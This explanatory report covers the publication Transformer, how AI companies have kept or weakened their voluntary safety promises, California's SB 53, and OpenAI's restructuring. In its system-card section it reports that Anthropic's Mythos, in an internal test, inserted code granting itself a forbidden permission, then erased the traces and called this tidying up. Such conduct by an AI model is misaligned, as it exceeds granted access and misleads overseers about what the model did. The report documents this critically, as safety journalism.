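# Transformer's reporting on AI companies' safety promises and OpenAI's restructuring

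## What is Transformer, and which promises does it check?

Transformer is an online publication about the politics of advanced artificial intelligence. Shakeel Hashim edits it from London, and its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI. It covers, among other things, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (later SpaceXAI). From 2023, these companies made public promises about how they would test their models and what they would disclose. At first, no law backed these promises. Transformer has tracked whether the companies kept them. It has also covered OpenAI's move from a capped-profit to a for-profit structure, and the companies' clashes with departing staff and outside critics.

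### From private digest to newsroom

Hashim was a journalist and editor at the Economist, the technology site Protocol and the finance publisher Finimize. He also ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism and advised AI safety organisations on their communications. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good, and many of its adherents consider a catastrophe caused by AI one of the world's most serious risks. Hashim disclosed this history in the launch post when he opened Transformer to the public in 2024. He also disclosed that his job at Tarbell was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work and advocacy. He wrote that neither organisation had editorial control, "but the potential for bias is there."

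By then Hashim had been sending the newsletter privately for a year, as a weekly summary, to several hundred people working on AI in government, universities and nonprofits. He ran it mostly alone until September 2025, when he relaunched Transformer with a staff. Jasper Jackson came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, a neuroscientist who had written for Vox and Wired, became the reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Jamie Condliffe took charge of a new opinion section. In an April 2026 job advertisement, Transformer said it had more than 11,000 subscribers and a newsroom of four, and that it aimed to reach at least 20,000 subscribers by the end of the year. Veronica Irwin's byline appears regularly in the later 2026 issues.

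The weekly briefing is Transformer's oldest format and contains the least original reporting. Hashim told Filan in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast interview released in January 2025, that most items get about a sentence and a link, and only the bigger stories get more. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the issue of 18 September 2026, began with three short news items. It then turned to a commentary by Hashim, who argued from published opinion polls that President Trump's hostility to slowing AI down was bad politics as well as bad policy. Three weeks earlier, *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) built a commentary about jobs around a Reuters story on Anthropic's plans for its investors. The facts in the briefing therefore usually come from other outlets, and Transformer adds the selection and the argument.

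Transformer's own reporting mostly appears in separate articles. Before the relaunch, Hashim worked with the journalist Garrison Lovely on a piece about SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill. Hashim told Filan that they examined claims about the bill by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and found them very misleading. Ford's first article for the relaunched site covered the fight over SB 53, the California law that later made some safety reporting compulsory. The explainers draw more on existing research. James Ball wrote one on the argument over AI's environmental impact, and Nikita Ostrovsky wrote one on why researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had criticised the way others test models for scheming. Outside authors write the opinion pieces.

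### System cards, safety frameworks and two sets of pledges

Most of the promises concern two kinds of document. One is the system card, which some companies call a model card, where a developer publishes what a model can do, which safety tests the developer ran, and where the model's limits lie. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos ran to 244 pages. Ford reviewed it for Transformer in April 2026 and pointed out an apparent contradiction. Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model so far, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable system can do more harm when it misbehaves. In one internal test, researchers caught the model inserting code that gave it a permission it was not supposed to have. The model then removed the traces and described this as tidying up.

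The main reason to want system cards is that outsiders would struggle to learn of such an episode if the developer published nothing. But relying on the developer also makes the cards weaker as evidence, because the company runs most of the tests, chooses which to describe and writes the description. A reporter can easily check whether a card exists and what day it appeared, but it is much harder to check whether the card is complete.

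A safety framework is a company's standing policy on dangerous abilities, which applies to successive models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December. Typically, the company picks a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and describes the level of ability at which a model would make that harm markedly more likely. It then tests its models against that threshold, and if a model reaches it, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI, for instance, sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It promises not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical",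 the safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

Some of the frameworks are much firmer than others. METR found that nine of the twelve include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". All twelve companies provided for revising their policies, so a developer can sometimes change a promise it finds inconvenient.

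The companies also made joint pledges to governments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House commitments. Eight more companies followed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. xAI, which Elon Musk had just launched, did not sign.

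It did sign the Seoul commitments of May 2024. The other fifteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, and four more companies joined later. The central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Signatories promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to be open, to some extent, about how they were carrying this out. Six of the original sixteen are missing from METR's list of companies with a published framework in December 2025: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

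Both sets of commitments were voluntary, and no law, regulator or penalty enforced them. Each company decided for itself what counted as complying. The remaining pressure was public embarrassment, which depends on someone reading the documents, noticing what is missing and writing about it.

California's SB 53 changed part of this. As METR quotes the law, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the law requires compliance, a company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law as well as a promise.

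### Views, money and rules

Transformer does not claim to be neutral. In the launch post, Hashim called it "unashamedly opinionated" and said he believed that AI needs regulation and that the powers behind it need more scrutiny. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) is more guarded. It says there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, meaning tools that would radically reshape society, and a chance that such tools would bring society-wide risks. The publication says it does not know how likely either is, or when either might happen. These core views do not include support for regulation, though it still appears in signed commentary.

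Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It manages the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. The entry does not list Transformer's share separately.

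Transformer's published rules bar funders from helping to choose stories or reviewing them. The rules also forbid advertising, sponsorship and payment for coverage. Transformer promises to disclose the connection when it writes about a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or hold AI-related funds, but they may hold broad index funds. Reporters do not have to disclose friendships, but one whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly and must disclose the relationship when writing about its competitors.

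Two further rules matter for stories about broken promises. Before publishing criticism of a person or company, Transformer undertakes to put the claims to them and to reflect the answer fairly where it is relevant. When it gets something wrong, it promises a visible note of what it changed and when, and repeats the correction in a later newsletter if a significant error went out by email. (The rules page itself gives 8 September 2025 as its last update, yet it already uses the name Coefficient Giving.)

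### The dispute over Tarbell's donors

The best-known criticism of this money concerns a different Tarbell programme, a fellowship in which reporters train for three months and then spend nine months in an outside newsroom (Tarbell Center, *Fellowship*). In the autumn of 2025, a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article on the news site Semafor, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. OpenAI objected that Tarbell paid the reporter and had received money from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risk and that featured in the story. It did not object to the facts. NBC added a disclosure.

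OpenAI had a point about that disclosure, which readers should have had from the start. But it is weak evidence that a donor bought a story. Manifund lists one grant from the institute, for $150,000, which is just over 0.5% of the money it records for Tarbell up to September 2026.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a broader charge. The paper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows, found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and noted that many of the angles were popular with effective altruists. But it didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so the finding is hard to interpret. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres, which plenty of journalists with no link to Tarbell also cover. The paper also acknowledged that negative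 headlines attract more readers no matter who pays for them.

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a strict firewall separates the centre's funding from its fellows' work and that Tarbell never directs assignments or angles. He said OpenAI was attacking the reporting's funders instead of responding to its findings. Coefficient Giving also denied any involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media confirmed that the fellows answer to the host newsroom's editors. Tani credited the fellows with scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but still thought editors should hesitate before hosting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view on the story.

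Neither article mentions Transformer, but their criticism could still apply to it, because the strongest part of Tarbell's defence doesn't cover it. A fellow at NBC has NBC's editors between the donor and the reader, while Transformer has no outside newsroom in that role. Tarbell publishes Transformer, and Hashim sits on Tarbell's leadership team, according to Transformer's staff page. Transformer's independence therefore depends on its own rules and the people who apply them.

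If the staff follow them, those rules prevent crude forms of influence, such as a donor editing a draft, a company paying for a profile, or a reporter trading on a story. They can't prevent subtler ones. A funder that believes AI is dangerous doesn't need to direct a newsroom whose founder already believed it, and staff who depend heavily on one funder know what they would lose if that funder left. The disclosure rule also covers only stories about funders, not stories about companies close to them, and Tani describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic. For a publication that compares Anthropic's conduct with OpenAI's, this gap matters more than the Future of Life Institute's $150,000. Like the promises Transformer checks, the rules are voluntary and have no outside enforcer.

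Money from people with a stake in AI is now common in journalism, and AI companies provide some of it. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, put OpenAI's cash grants to American newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google gave. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, would not vet donors for their politics but still urged caution about OpenAI. Tarbell is also expanding, and in October 2026 Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. Editor & Publisher's reprint of the article's opening, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026), lists $480,000 for an NPR video podcast on AI and $250,000 for an NPR reporting desk.

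How much any of this should count against a Transformer story depends on the kind of claim in it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, anyone could check that the card was missing, whatever they thought of Coefficient Giving. Readers have to trust the newsroom far more when a story relies on an unnamed former employee's account, or on a judgement about which company's lapse deserves the headline.

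## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and people disagree about whether this broke a promise. Hashim said it did in *Google breaks its promises*, the commentary that opened that week's briefing from Transformer.

### Google's missing report

In the White House commitments, Google agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The scope was "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Each report was supposed to describe the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

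To show that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell within that scope, Hashim cited Google's own announcement, which called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". The announcement didn't mention safety. Because Google hadn't published any report on the model, Hashim concluded that it had broken its promise. He also pointed to similar promises in the Seoul commitments, where Google had agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, had not replied to his request for comment by the time he published.

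The argument about scope is strong. Google could hardly advertise a model as the best available and then say it fell short of the frontier, even if winning on many benchmarks doesn't strictly prove that a model is more powerful overall. The conclusion is weaker because the clause sets no deadline. Hashim wrote only a few days after the model's release, and a report could still have been on its way.

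Transformer returned to this objection in a later article, *We need to know what's happening with AI*, published soon after a spring 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. The author acknowledged the argument that the commitments don't specifically require a model card on release day, and called Google's behaviour concerning "even if Google didn't technically break its commitment". This is more cautious than the March commentary, though the author did not say the objection was correct. The author also disclosed having a partner who worked at Google DeepMind, which is relevant because the concession helps Google.

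If the promise really has no deadline, it isn't worth much. A company could release a model, publish the test results a year later and still say it had complied.

On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it still had not published a model card (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Fortune's headline called this an "apparent violation", which was more careful than Transformer's headline. Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government's AI safety institutes had tested the model. At Seoul, the companies had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risk. They could withhold details that would increase risk or expose commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the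 public benefit, but naming a government tester seems unlikely to do either.

Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. It described the March release as a "preview" and said in May that the fuller report would accompany the final version. Anyone could use the preview, so the risks to the public began in March, though Google might have a second defence if a preview doesn't count as a public release.

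In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that the lawmakers relied on the Seoul commitments and criticised the card for including almost nothing about outside testing. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5, which answered the question it had left open in April.

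Google was clearly late, which defeated much of the purpose of the promise, though it is arguable whether it broke the exact words of the White House clause. Hashim had also warned that, without a card, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had run any safety tests. That was true in March, but if Google's later statements are accurate, it did run them.

### OpenAI's late card and missing card

OpenAI also launched Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, without a system card, and published one weeks later. When Hashim asked about it, OpenAI gave him some information about its safety testing, which was better than no answer but didn't replace a public report. Hashim mentioned this in the March commentary but still considered Gemini 2.5 Pro the most significant release he could think of without any safety information.

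OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 and said none was necessary. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

This defence depends on what "current" means in the White House clause. If it means the frontier on the day of release, a company can skip the report for any model that another product already beats. If it means the frontier of July 2023, when OpenAI signed, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly within scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualifies on either reading, so the case against Google is stronger than the case against OpenAI over GPT-4.1. The first reading is more natural, but it leaves a gap, because a model slightly behind the best can still be dangerous, especially if far more people use it.

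Transformer's case for transparency also rests on reasons other than keeping promises. *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued that outside experts can catch mistakes in a company's tests, and cited the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of a problem OpenAI's own tests had missed. Disclosure also gives others time to prepare. If a company learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately.

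In the article, Transformer therefore called for detailed test results, forecasts of the risks companies expect over the coming months and years, and whistleblower protection in addition to model cards, with independent audits as a possible alternative. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, expected companies to break their safety policies "at least in spirit" if dangerous abilities arrived within a few years, because they wouldn't have time to prepare. Transformer disclosed that it received funding from Open Philanthropy.

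The two pieces differ on the remedy. In March, Hashim concluded that only regulation would make companies behave responsibly. The later article presented transparency as a much lighter measure than regulation. That may make it easier to achieve, but it doesn't settle what happens when a company discloses a serious risk and releases the model anyway.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

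Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) implied that the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the new version drops that language. It also turns some of Anthropic's future obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a reasoned case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

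Anthropic kept its existing protections and added two kinds of document. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it decided to go ahead. These reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company says are not hard commitments.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing the policy. First, it said that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, it said the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic also cited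 "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Whether this counts as a broken promise depends partly on how firm the promise was. An escape clause in the old policy, which Anthropic had broadened in the policy's second version, let the company lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding. People who trusted Anthropic more than its rivals because of that commitment had good reason to feel misled.

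Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be judging its own progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was harsher, asking in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

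The honesty argument is a fair defence of the new text, but it doesn't replace the warning a pause would have given governments. A pause would have been a visible sacrifice, so it would have shown that Anthropic was seriously worried. A Risk Report that finds high risk and then justifies deployment is a much weaker signal. The policy has also kept changing. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

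The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

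The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about the company.

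The letter grades combine many separate judgements, so they reveal little about any particular promise. The finding about pauses is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. It is also unfavourable to the company the reviewers ranked first, which they urged to reverse its February change.

### The first tests of SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about whether they are doing so. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model "before, or concurrently with," its deployment. The White House commitments had no such deadline.

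Transformer welcomed the law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. In that week's briefing, *OpenAI's descent into slop*, Hashim emphasised that companies would now have to follow their own safety policies, and wrote that the law protected contractors who reported safety breaches. However, according to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill removed contractors from those protections, so Hashim's summary was probably out of date on that point. Another change cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

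The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that this rating required extra protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests had found no such ability, though OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

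A court would have to interpret OpenAI's framework to settle that dispute. The allegation against SpaceXAI five months later was simpler because it concerned a missing document.

The company, then still called xAI, already had a poor record. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published the card in August and said in its first version that the UK AI Security Institute had evaluated the model. According to Transformer's *Bubbles can still change the world*, xAI soon removed every mention of that evaluation.

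Soon afterwards xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time on a truthfulness test, although the company's new safety policy set a limit of 50%. Transformer included this in a briefing, but The Information published the original report. In that report, *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew credited the watchdog AI Lab Watch with spotting the breach. SB 53 was not yet in force.

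The law was in force when SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the model as the company's smartest so far. In that week's Transformer briefing, *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, Ford wrote that SpaceXAI had published some benchmark results but no safety information. She quoted the law's deadline and said the release may have broken it. She added that if this couldn't trigger enforcement, it was hard to imagine what would.

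Ford attributed the allegation to the Midas Project. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* did too, so it isn't independent confirmation. Ford's item includes no response from SpaceXAI and doesn't say whether she asked for one. She also cited the company's F in the Future of Life Institute's index without mentioning that the institute had given money to Transformer's publisher. Neither omission changes the main fact, but a critic of Transformer would look for such omissions.

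SpaceXAI produced its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, six days after the launch. It includes tests of the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. On one test of offensive hacking skills, with the usual safeguards off, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, close to the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Outsiders would want to see this kind of result before a launch.

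The card makes Ford's description out of date, but it also supports the allegation. If the card is the transparency report that SB 53 requires, SpaceXAI published it late, which is itself a breach of the law. SpaceXAI could still argue that it had published the required information elsewhere by 8 July, but it is not known to have made that argument or to have answered the allegation at all. California has announced no enforcement action over Grok 4.5. That doesn't rule out an investigation, since the attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny one.

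Even a successful case might not hurt the company much. The maximum civil penalty in the Assembly's analysis is $1 million, while SpaceX, the parent company, was trying to raise $75 billion from investors in June. The law also lets companies largely decide what goes in their safety plans. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the requirement as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A company that finds its plan too demanding can rewrite it, as Anthropic did.

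By June 2026, Hashim wanted companies held to more than their own plans. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, he praised a draft federal bill that would have independent auditors judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its plan. He acknowledged the bill's drawback, a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models, and doubted it would pass.

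SpaceXAI is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues, among other things, that the requirement violates its First Amendment right to free speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (July 2026) explains why the case could affect SB 53. If the appeal judges apply the strictest free speech test and strike down AB 2013, companies could attack almost any disclosure law on the same grounds. Even the intermediate test that the lower court used would give them a stronger basis for suing. The headline describes the worst case, though, and the people Transformer quoted all opposed the lawsuit. One of them, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said SpaceXAI's chances of winning were "probably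 pretty low".

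## What did Transformer report about OpenAI's restructuring?

A company can usually rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did. OpenAI had also built some of its promises into its legal structure, and these were harder to change because the attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue to block a change. They examined the restructuring for more than a year. Transformer covered part of the process in its weekly briefing and published its fullest account, the explainer *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, after OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October 2025.

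### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means everyone.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. Investors and employees had a right to some of its profits, up to a limit, rather than ordinary shares. Transformer gave the limit as 100 times the value of what they originally held, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes him. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the article,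 had earlier worked with Hashim on the SB 1047 story.

OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft, the main investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI.

### From the first plan to the final deal

In September 2024, news broke that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October, and OpenAI announced the plan on 27 December, three months after the news broke (not two, as stated in Transformer's explainer). OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares in it, as Fortune (2024) reported, and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

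OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough capital. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), an investment round it had already raised, led by SoftBank, also required it to finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general to block the plan. The coalition argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, which is not the same as building AGI. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but the company still intended to remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that the caps had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but didn't in a world with many strong competitors. Transformer's explainer leaves out this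 reversal and goes straight from the 2024 plan to the final deal.

In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), announced a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft on 11 September and said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. Transformer's briefing that week, *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, summarised the news alongside other outlets' reporting. It noted that the attorneys general had threatened to block the restructuring after deaths linked to ChatGPT. It also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives were considering leaving California over the opposition, along with OpenAI's denial. The first term of the agreement California signed with OpenAI on 27 October was that the company would keep its headquarters in the state.

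Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the original plan and the final deal. The main differences are these:

| | Old structure | Plan of December 2024 | Deal of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit's control** | Managed the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
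| **Investors' profits** | Capped | Caps not mentioned | Uncapped |
| **Nonprofit's financial stake** | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| **Control of AGI** | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

### What the explainer got right and wrong

Transformer set out who owned the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. At those values, the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft gained access to OpenAI's models, including any human-level AI, until 2032. Under its previous contract, it would have lost access once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI.

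The explainer combined company announcements, Delaware's statement and published criticism, and contained little reporting of its own. Most of it matches the official documents. It correctly reported that the Foundation would keep its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It also reported that the company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

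Transformer described the nonprofit's veto as one of the commitments that came out of the agreements with the attorneys general, but the committee already had this power. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the committee "has and will continue to have" it. The attorneys general therefore did something valuable by preserving this safeguard through the restructuring, but they did not create it.

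Transformer wrongly reported that the Foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove directors, and Obsolete wrote much the same. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) uses the word "sole" only for appointing them. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition worried that investors could use this power against directors who cared too much about the mission. That would be difficult for now. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it.

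The explainer understated the change when it called the new arrangement "largely consistent with the status quo" because the nonprofit still technically controlled the company. The nonprofit used to manage the business, and the duty to put the mission first applied to everything it did. Now that duty binds the company's directors only on safety and security. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example of a decision where commercial interests might conflict with the mission but the duty wouldn't apply.

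Transformer also said little about enforcement. Under California's memorandum, the company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and the state can hire experts to review such changes at the Foundation's expense. These terms give outsiders some way to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises, which the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 mostly lacked.

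### What the nonprofit gave up

Suppose an early investor put $10 million into OpenAI under a cap of 100 times its investment, so it could receive at most $1 billion. If its claim would be worth $1.5 billion without the cap, the old structure would give the extra $500 million to the nonprofit. The new structure has no cap, so the investor would hold ordinary shares and keep that money.

The Foundation gets no part of that $500 million, but it owns 26% of the company. For every $500 million added to the whole company's value, the Foundation's stake gains $130 million, whether or not any investor would have reached a cap. If OpenAI does moderately well, the Foundation is probably better off than before, because the old nonprofit reportedly had only about 2% and the caps would have produced nothing. But if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, the Foundation gets about a quarter of the gains instead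 of nearly everything above the caps. Its share could also shrink if the company issues more stock.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Transformer didn't report that condition, but it pointed out that OpenAI "conspicuously" hadn't disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive. Starting from $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Obsolete cited a report in The Information that the Foundation could then receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But outsiders can't calculate how much of the lost profit the warrant would replace without knowing how many shares it covers.

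Transformer suggested that the nonprofit might be getting a bad deal, citing the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought a fair transaction would leave it with more than half the company. According to Obsolete, Mowshowitz valued control alone at 20–40% of the company, before counting the profits above the caps. To show how large those profits could be, Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's models to describe a future in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. With the caps in place, Microsoft would get less than 1% of that, and most of the rest would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's current 27% stake would be worth more than $8 trillion. These numbers are very speculative, as is the AGI business that OpenAI was asking investors to fund.

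OpenAI argues in its defence that a smaller share of a company that can raise money is worth more than a larger share of one that can't. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI accused its critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Lovely reported that OpenAI also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit structure. OpenAI says the Foundation, with its shares and warrant, is likely to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

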